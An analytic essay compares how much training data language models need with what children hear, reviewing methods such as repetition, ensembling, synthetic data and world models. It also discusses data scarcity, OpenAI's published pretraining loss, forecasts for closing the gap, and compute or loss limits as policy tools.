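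Knoche still gives size some weight, because evolution could add synapses more easily than it could lengthen a childhood. Byrnes grants that the picture of the brain as a gigantic language model "hangs together" but thinks it is wrong, partly because brains keep learning throughout life and cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

### Reading the same text again

Researchers usually express the benefit of a training method as a multiple of the data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes the procedure, which is to measure a reference method's loss with different amounts of data and work out how much data it would need to match the new method. If the reference needs 600 million tokens to reach the loss that the new method reaches with 200 million, the new method is three times as data efficient as the reference, so any method can look good against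 a weak reference.

The simplest way to reduce the need for new text is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text lower the loss on unseen text almost as much as one pass over new text with the same total number of tokens, which takes the same amount of compute.

After that the benefit fades and then reverses. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. Loss on new text was lowest after 9 to 14 passes, then rose while loss on the training text kept falling. The models were overfitting, which means they were learning details peculiar to the training text. Loss on new text began to rise after fewer passes in larger models.

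### Weight decay and groups of models

Weight decay, an old remedy for overfitting, moves every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Repeated examples of a pattern counteract this shrinkage in the parameters that encode it, while what the model learned from a quirk of one page tends to fade.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a developer could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computing. That is about 150 million words, close to a twelve-year-old's total at Patel's rate. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, bigger models were always better. The best model they trained matched what the standard method would achieve with 2.09 times the data. Extrapolating to unlimited model size raised that multiple only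 to 2.29.

Training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions, a technique called ensembling, saved more data. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The paper's headline factor, 5.17, is again an extrapolation, this time to infinitely many infinitely large models. Tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens showed similar savings.

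Yang, Miao and Bordelon explain why averaging helps and why it eventually stops helping. In their simplified mathematical model, the error of M averaged networks is:

error = shared part + individual part ÷ M

The individual part comes from each network's random start, and in their model this is the part that grows when training goes on too long. Averaging across networks cancels it, so a group can benefit from longer training than a single network. The shared part includes mistakes that every network makes because they all read the same limited text, and adding more networks does not remove it. In their language experiments, four models together beat a single model of twice the width trained with the same amount of computing.

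A group of models takes more compute to run than a single model, but developers can avoid most of the extra compute by training one new model on text the group generates. Kim and colleagues did this with eight models, combining the generated text with the original data. The new model was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the group's improvement.

The method worked even better on models that had already been trained. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests when combined. A single copy trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%, so the method reduced the data needed by a factor of 17.5. Part of that saving comes from a weak baseline, though. The single copy used another team's settings, and on the 4 billion tokens, updating the parameters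 after smaller batches of text raised a single copy's score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

The company Q Labs has pushed this furthest. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They started only a few models from different random points, rather than training every member of the group from scratch. They trained each of these in short cycles, first with large changes to the parameters and then with small ones, and saved a copy at the end of each cycle. Each new copy also learned from the previous copy's predictions. They averaged the copies, giving more weight to those that helped most on text set aside from training.

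Their best result was a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency over nanochat, an open recipe for training small models. Ordinary ensembling alone gave about a 10-fold gain, so the new techniques added a further factor of only 1.3. The best result also took 960 passes through the text in total.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (October 2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues worked out rules for setting weight decay and the size of training steps in models too big to tune by trial and error. With 100 million tokens and fixed settings, the best achievable loss got worse once training used more than about 10¹⁹ operations. With their rules and ensembling, loss kept improving and fell below 3.20, compared with 3.35 under the earlier recipe. If loss falls with extra data as it did in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, this improvement is equivalent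 to having roughly 1.6 times as much data.

More computing power can't always produce a better model in a reasonable time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that getting the best results from repeated text can require a prohibitive number of sequential training steps. Adding chips doesn't allow these steps to run at the same time, because each one depends on the result of the one before.

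### Rewritten text and invented worlds

A person learns more from reading three books about the French Revolution, each with a different emphasis, than from reading one of them three times. Developers can imitate this by having a model rewrite the text they have. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model rewrite each of 164,000 web pages up to 32 times. Training on the originals and the rewrites together worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much original data. Joining all versions of a page into one long document raised this figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part of a page leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

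The Llama model that did the rewriting was trained on trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have affected the results. The researchers think the method would work with a model trained only on the original text, but at this scale such a model writes too poorly for them to test this.

Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem with synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They searched a corpus for pairs of documents on related subjects and trained a model to write the second after reading the first, which requires learning what the two have in common. They then used the model to write new documents from the old ones. Everything except the software that found the pairs came from the corpus.

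With models of 3 billion and 6 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens, this method beat plain repetition. It achieved up to about 60% of the gain in question-answering accuracy that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought. If accuracy rises by the same amount with every doubling of the data, the method was worth up to about six times the data, rather than 12, because each additional page improves accuracy less than the one before.

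Language models can benefit from training data that contains no language. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells changes step by step according to a rule, such as "a cell turns black if exactly two of its neighbours are black". In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Dan Lee, Seungwook Han and colleagues generated sequences from many such rules and discarded those that were too regular or too chaotic. To predict how each sequence would continue, their model had to infer the rule behind it.

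After 160 million tokens of this, the model learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. Warming up on ten times as much web text helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the model's attention layers. The model had apparently learned to look for hidden rules before it saw any text, which resembles an inheritance that a small genome could plausibly supply.

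### Practising in imagination

A chess player can try out a move mentally before making it. Programs can do something similar with a world model, a network that learns to predict what will follow an action. The program acts for a while in the real environment, trains the world model on what happened, and then practises on sequences the world model generates, which can far outnumber the real ones.

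EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2024, combines this with planning. Before each move, it predicts the results of several possible actions and devotes most of its computation to the promising ones. It also re-evaluates old experience using its improved model. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 and its mean 2.43, where 1 is the human benchmark.

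The mean overstates how well the program did against people, since it beat them on only 15 of the games. On *Asterix*, a fast game with frequent points, it scored 62,000 against a person's 8,500. On *Private Eye*, where points are rare and the player has to explore a city, it scored 100 against about 70,000. A world model learned from two hours of play can't help much with places the program has never been or rewards it has never received. People start *Private Eye* already knowing that a detective looks for clues.

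Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing it. It trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely inside that model. Reaching diamonds takes thousands of correct decisions, and Dreamer 4 did much better than earlier programs that imitated people and used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of those hours included a record of key presses and mouse movements, so the rest could have been ordinary video, which is far easier to collect.

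Knoche considers world models one of the main things missing from language model training. A commenter on his post replied that companies often have a better option, such as running the software a model writes during training, which takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting what the software would do. World models should help most where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in a kitchen or a chemistry laboratory.

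### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes doubts that we can learn much about people from these results. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, in one case 40 million times. If somebody showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 39,999,900, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard the total of 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

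He adds that imagination takes time. Someone replaying yesterday's conversation takes in little of today's, so the replay replaces new experience instead of adding to it. In his view, repeated passes and imagined games help an engineer who has plenty of computing power and little data, but they are mostly irrelevant to comparing people with machines.

One commenter suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and many times faster than real life, but Byrnes found this implausible. A single training run in the *q0* experiments could go through its text 128 times, and a person who replayed every conversation that often at normal speed would need 128 lifetimes. If brains rely on repetition nearly this much, they must compress what they replay or replay only a small selection.

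Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A company that can't get more recordings of surgery cares only about how many real operations its model has to see. Someone who wants to know whether the brain has a better learning method needs to count the rehearsal as well. EfficientZero V2 is much less impressive by the second count, because it does a vast amount of rehearsal on top of its two hours of play.

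### The gains beside the gap

| Method | Data saved | Compared with | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited parameters (calculated) | 7 to 8.5 times | A compute-optimal model | Unlimited |
| Four passes over the text | Almost 4 times | One pass | None, compared with using new text |
| Heavy weight decay | 2.1 times | Repeated text, usual settings | Bigger models |
| Heavy weight decay and five models | 3.75 times | Repeated text, usual settings | Five models to train |
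| *q0* | 12.9 times | The nanochat recipe | 960 passes |
| Rewriting by an outside model | 1.5 to 1.8 times | Original text only | Up to 32 rewrites per page |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Perhaps 6 times | Repeated text | Finding pairs and writing new documents |
| Cellular automata first | 1.4 to 1.6 times | Ordinary text only | Very little |
| Dreamer 4 | About 100 times | Earlier *Minecraft* programs | Imagined practice |
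| *Gap between recent open models and a well-read adult* | *28,000 to 68,000 times* | | |

Multiplying the rows together would overstate the combined gain, because many of them count the same improvement. The figure for *q0* already includes heavy weight decay and ensembling, as well as most of the benefit of size, since its model had 18 parameters for every token of text. Some methods also have overlapping effects. Training on text written by another model of the same size improves a single model, but in the 2026 rewriting study it gave an ensemble no further benefit. Rewriting by an outside model did add to the gain from ensembling, presumably because it provides something that averaging can't.

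Even if these savings could be multiplied together, they would not close the gap. The product of 12.9 for *q0*, 1.8 for rewriting, 1.6 for cellular automata and 7 for unlimited size is about 260, which leaves a factor of more than 100 unexplained. The Dreamer result can't account for the rest, since it concerns a video game and uses a different reference. The savings in *q0* and the weight-decay experiments also come from at most 1.6 billion tokens of text, and nobody has shown that they hold for a corpus 10,000 times as large.

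The *q0* models offer a more direct check, because their 100 million tokens are about what a talkative home supplies in six years. The best group answered 49% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly, where guessing usually scores about 25%. On questions about everyday physical tasks with two possible answers, it got 68%. These models got far more out of their text than ordinary training would have, and they would still struggle in a primary school classroom. (A child would also have had years of handling objects, which the models had not.)

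Patel therefore seems right that making current models bigger won't give them human sample efficiency. He also concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, but that is less informative than it sounds. Kim and colleagues found that better training moves the whole curve, so a model needs several times less data at every size they tested. People could be on a different curve because they learn in an entirely different way, or because they have a few dozen improvements of this sort that nobody has found yet.

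Most of the savings in data require a lot of computing. The 960 passes in *q0* took about 10²¹ operations. Under the 2022 rules, a developer with plenty of text could use the same computing to train a model of about 3 billion parameters on 59 billion tokens, nearly 600 times as much text as *q0* used. Companies had little reason to develop such methods while text was plentiful, so the size of the present gap partly reflects their use of the cheapest way to train models.

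Most of the table fits Knoche's expectation that better learning will keep requiring more computing. For Byrnes to be right, a method would have to reduce both data and computing by an enormous factor. Cellular automata save a little of both, which shows that one method can do so, but a factor of 1.6 is far less than would be needed to train a human-level mind on one gaming computer.

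## Whether running out of data would close the gap quickly

Developers have been able to neglect data efficiency because text was plentiful, but they may be running out of it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for some repeated training on the same text. Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that developers would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

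Some people expect a data shortage to force developers to invent a learner that needs as little data as a person, closing the gap within a few years. For that to happen, scarcity has to push developers towards efficient learning, not just towards other kinds of data. A much better method also has to exist, and its discovery has to change what AI systems can do before people have much time to adjust. Any of these conditions could hold without the others.

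### How much text is left

Alibaba's Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 12% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock. Patel's range for frontier models goes up to hundreds of trillions, which would be most of the stock.

The date when text runs out also depends on how developers divide their computing between model size and training text. At the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last until training runs reached 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which it expected in 2028. But many developers prefer smaller models trained on more text. With the same computing, a model a tenth of the size can be trained on ten times as much text, which gives it 100 times as many tokens per parameter. Epoch AI calculated that developers who exceeded the optimal ratio 100-fold would run out in 2025, and those who exceeded it fivefold would run out by 2027.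 In September 2026, Patel and Han wrote that frontier models exceed the optimal ratio by up to 100 times. If so, the largest companies may already have run out of public text.

In 2022 Epoch AI predicted that developers would use up the high-quality text by 2024, which turned out to be too early. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times as large. They also found that training on the same text several times improves models. So the usable stock can grow even if nobody writes anything new. *A Stargate for Data*, an essay that calls for a vast effort to collect training data, still uses the figure of 300 trillion tokens.

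Running out of data would not by itself shrink the gap. Training corpora grew 72-fold from GPT-3 to Qwen 3 while children heard no more than before, so the ratio of model data to human data also grew 72-fold. A fixed stock of text would stop that growth at about a million to one, since the stock is 300 trillion tokens and a twenty-year-old has heard about 270 million.

Developers could also delay the problem by building bigger models. In a simple calculation, Epoch AI fixed the training text at 300 trillion tokens and let the number of parameters grow. The gains levelled off only after they matched those from about 100 times more computing under ordinary scaling.

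### What developers did as text ran short

The most important response to the shortage of data so far has been reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good text on the internet, but that techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

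Reinforcement learning still needs problems to practise on, though, and *A Stargate for Data* argues that developers are running short of hard ones too.

Companies have therefore started to pay for data. The essay estimates that they spend about $7 billion a year on outside suppliers and forecasts more than $100 billion by 2030. One supplier, Mercor, reportedly has $2 billion in revenue and a few million experts under contract. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and a startup called Mechanize turns real software into practice tasks. In 2024 Epoch AI predicted that spending on data would overtake spending on computing if data became the bottleneck, but $7 billion is still small compared with the trillions that companies are putting into computing, according to the essay.

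Developers also make their own training text, known as synthetic data. In 2024 Epoch AI considered it reliable only in narrow fields like mathematics and coding. A later Epoch AI newsletter describes a general shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks developers want models to do well.

All of this is mostly a search for more data. *A Stargate for Data* defends that choice by arguing that present methods already work, while fundamental progress on data efficiency is "slow and highly unpredictable". It adds that no method, however efficient, can learn from data that doesn't exist, such as a company's undocumented procedures. But new employees learn those procedures by working there for a few months. A system that learned as efficiently as they do could learn the same way, without anyone compiling a dataset first.

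Buying data may also get harder. A reader of the essay replied that many publishers who sold text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it. He thinks AI companies should instead be forced to build models that learn on the job, inside the firm that owns the data. Scarcity could still push developers towards efficient learning, but only once the alternatives become expensive enough. So far they have cost less than waiting for a breakthrough.

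### Better textbooks or better pupils

In September, Patel and Han mainly wanted to find out how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Then they calculated how much computing each combination needed to reach the same score.

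Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, with the 2025 one, OLMo-2, cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding the two effects together accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. But the savings in computing overlap. Changing both at once cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 44.

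These figures measure computing, so they must be converted to estimate savings in data. In a compute-optimal model, the amount of text grows with the square root of the computing. A recipe that needs 3.7 times less computing would then need about 1.9 times less text, an improvement of some 12% a year. The better collections also let a model reach a given score with fewer tokens, but they do so by improving the text rather than the model's ability to learn from it.

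The experiment probably understates what the recipes achieved. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a hundredth of what the best *q0* result took. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design went into keeping huge training runs from failing, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a small run. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre pages as well as good ones. They didn't test reinforcement learning, expert demonstrations or synthetic data, which developers turned to when text ran short.

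Still, the result supports Patel's doubt that models have become much better at learning from data. It also suggests a reason for pretraining to slow down. Most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl, and selecting from it again can bring only limited gains.

Other estimates of progress are far higher. One guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, including gains from post-training. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about a million in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and the two networks' designs don't differ enough to easily explain a gain that large. The newsletter suggests that most of it came from better data, along with a few methods that help more in larger training runs. Like Patel and Han, the newsletter measures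 computing, and a method can save a great deal of computing without saving any data.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the paper by OpenAI's chief scientist that released them (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. OpenAI had tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

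According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Nearly all of the recent improvement came in a few months. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

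Scarcity may have produced a better learner here, but a bigger model, more text, longer training or a larger share of code in the training mix would also lower the loss. OpenAI plotted the chart against dates, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see it plotted against training compute. Judging sample efficiency would also require knowing how many tokens each model was trained on and how often they were repeated.

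In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. In this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. When it solved its problems around March 2026, two years of research took effect at once, and the company had plenty of unused computing power to apply it. The explanation fits the dates, though gw doesn't claim to know that it is right. If it is, the steep line is partly a delayed improvement that would otherwise have been spread over 2024 and 2025.

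There are also reasons to doubt the flat part of the record. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and that the chart may not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer put 10% more text into each token, the loss per token of a model that predicted the text equally well would rise from 0.91 to 1.00. That could hide real progress around 2024, but it wouldn't explain a steep fall two years later. Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

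Loss would also be a poor way to detect a more data-efficient learner among the largest models. By the corrected Chinchilla law, limited data adds only 0.016 to the web-text loss of a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. A method that got ten times as much out of each token would lower that loss by about 0.009. OpenAI's loss on code fell by more than twice that amount in an average year before 2026, so a tenfold gain in data efficiency could go almost unnoticed. Although the record is good evidence that pretraining is improving quickly again, it provides almost no information about how much data pretraining needs.

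### Whether a much better method exists

For Byrnes, the human brain settles the question of whether such a method is possible. It also gives him an idea of the price. He guesses that a system with human abilities, working at human speed, would need only "one consumer gaming GPU", even if it had to learn everything from scratch. (A GPU is the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models.)

The brain is strong evidence that a learner can manage with little data, but much weaker evidence that it can manage with little computing. Byrnes says his hardware estimate rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only slightly on its sample efficiency. Somebody could therefore find a learner that needs as little data as a child and still need a data centre to run it.

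A large gaming GPU has about 32 gigabytes of memory and performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. A network with one parameter for each synapse in the brain would need about 6,000 times that much memory, and one pass through a person's lifetime of words would take about 50 years on this chip. Byrnes rejects the comparison between synapses and parameters, so this rough calculation doesn't refute his estimate, but it does show that his learner would have to use memory and computing, as well as data, far more efficiently than a language model does.

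Knoche expects the gap to close bit by bit, through methods that mostly use extra computing power, and doubts that anyone will train such a system with even 1,000 times the computing power of the best gaming GPU.

The known methods fit his view, but engineers developed them while improving networks of the present type, so they aren't evidence of what a very different design would need. Another reader of *A Stargate for Data* mentions that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after one electric shock. Even a tiny brain can therefore learn some things from a single example. But a fly is born with circuits for smells and for harm and only has to connect them, which is much simpler than learning a subject like tax law.

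Epoch AI took a middle position in 2024. It couldn't predict which innovation would work, but it considered data efficiency, synthetic data, and learning from images and other material the most likely, and it expected the growing investment in them to succeed. It is reasonable to expect some improvement, but this forecast doesn't specify how much.

### How quickly a discovery would matter

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the best recent example of a method that spread fast. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, and during 2025 the method became central to training every frontier model. A commenter on Knoche's post argues that somebody could prototype an efficient learner at any time, and that companies could then scale it to the frontier within a year in the same way.

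The change to reinforcement learning had a large but not instantaneous effect on capabilities. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, as measured by Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. Some people credit Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic made the same change to reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. If so, even a major new method took about a year to spread from one leading company to another.

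It also helped with some tasks more than others. One of the four capability measures Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration. That measure uses unusual machine learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks.

An efficient learner might spread faster or slower than this. Reinforcement learning could start from models companies had already trained and problems already online, while a new design might need new software and a new round of pretraining before it beat the old one. But once it worked, it would not need thousands of custom practice tasks for each profession, so its effects could reach many jobs quickly.

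Forethought describes a scenario in which the shortage of text hardly matters. Companies first use today's methods, which need a lot of data, to train AIs that do AI research as well as people. Those AIs then search for an efficient learner inside a data centre. They can reuse the same text in each experiment, so they don't need more of it. Once they succeed, the new learner masters ordinary jobs from the same messy experience that people learn from. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries it could automate most work within about a year.

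One objection is that a learning method developed on computer tasks may fail in a hospital or a factory. Forethought replies that learning methods transfer well to new domains, even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the program AlphaZero learned both games by the same method. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it now works for images, sound and robots. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to learn string theory. Forethought proposes testing this kind of transfer by developing a method on mathematics and coding, then trying it on *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems.

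The examples are persuasive, but they are all successes. EfficientZero V2 used one method on every Atari game and still failed at *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare. Rewards are also rare in many real jobs. A lawyer, for example, may wait two years to find out whether an argument worked.

Besides the paradigm tax, Forethought expects data quality to slow the search. So far, developers have improved their data partly by extracting what human experts know. Once AIs are better than experts, they will have to construct better examples themselves, which takes more computing. Forethought also isn't sure that training from scratch will ever match people. It thinks other routes, such as learning within a very long prompt or from synthetic data, might work instead.

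Some methods also show their value only in large experiments. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design, the LSTM, in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Researchers who tested only small networks would have underrated it. If an efficient learner behaves like this, automated researchers can't find it with millions of tiny experiments, and the computing available for large ones will limit their speed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such methods weaken the case for an explosion in AI progress but thinks the effect is probably small. His conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures.

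OpenAI, at least, thinks fast progress is possible. Pachocki writes in his post that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. These would be advances in methods for predicting text, and some might reduce the computing needed rather than the data.

### How long a steady improvement would take

If models need G times as much data as people, and the amount they need falls by a factor of r each year, the gap closes after:

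years = ln G ÷ ln r

The table applies this to a 100,000-fold gap, roughly the one between Llama 3 and a twelve-year-old. It also applies it to a 1,000-fold gap, which is what would remain if unfair comparison accounted for a factor of 100.

| Fall in data needed each year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 100,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 times (rough conversion from Patel and Han's model recipes) | 61 | 102 |
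| 2 times | 10 | 17 |
| 3 times | 6 | 10 |
| 10 times | 3 | 5 |
| 50 times | 2 | 3 |

Estimates of how long the gap would take to close range from a few years to a century, and nobody has measured a trend reliable enough to narrow that range. The rates of 2, 10 and 50 match the bottom, middle and top of Epoch AI's guess, and other researchers have estimated 3, but all of these rates are for computing, not data. Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has risen. The first row is based on a small experiment, and its conversion to data is approximate.

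The forecast date for closing the gap depends more on the assumed rate of improvement than on the assumed size of the gap. If sample efficiency improves tenfold each year, a 100,000-fold gap takes only two years longer to close than a 1,000-fold gap. The long dispute over which ratio is correct matters much more if progress is slow.

Even steady improvement could feel sudden. If a 100,000-fold gap shrank tenfold a year, models would still need ten times as much data as people after four years, and would match them by the end of the fifth. But employers would notice earlier, because each fall in training costs would make rarer tasks worth automating.

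### Warning time and limits on computing power

If Byrnes is right, a small group could make the discovery without buying an unusual number of chips, so outsiders would have little warning and limits on computing would not prevent it. The inventors might have some time to notice what they had, because a system that learns at human speed and needs as much experience as a human would take years to become capable, unless they could supply that experience faster than a person gets it.

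If Knoche is right, there is more time, and limits on training would continue to work because few companies could pay for the computing. He is less confident about what happens after training, because a company might compress the finished system until it ran on a single gaming GPU. Limits on computing could then control who trains such a system but not who uses a stolen copy.

A fixed limit would also weaken with time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations can achieve after two years what would have taken 10²⁸ at the start. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the limit would weaken only fourfold over those two years. A regulator who wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to keep lowering the limit, and would need to know how fast the required computing was falling.

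On the route Forethought describes, AI research would be automated before anyone had an efficient learner, and that automation would be the warning. Lorica plans to track AI's share of the work of developing new models in 2027, but outsiders can know that share only if the companies disclose it. Limits on computing would still help, since the automated researchers need chips for their experiments, but a limit on the size of single training runs would not stop thousands of smaller ones.

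If companies just keep buying data, the gap may stay open for a long time while AI takes over one job after another. *A Stargate for Data* predicts that the speed of automation will depend directly on how fast companies can collect data about each part of the economy. Contracts with accountants or surgeons to record their work would then show which job AI would take over next, perhaps a year or more ahead.

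Pachocki has suggested limiting loss instead of computing power. Companies would agree on a series of loss levels and promise not to go below each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a limit on chips, this would cover a method that predicted text better with less computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's loss curve, but noted that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

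Such a limit might also not apply to an efficient learner. People seem to be worse than GPT-2 at predicting the next token, so a machine that learned as they do could have a high loss and still learn any job in a few months. A more direct warning sign would be the amount of data that each year's best method needs to reach a fixed level of skill. Companies could measure this by training a new model every year on the same 100 million words, as the BabyLM teams do, and publishing its scores.
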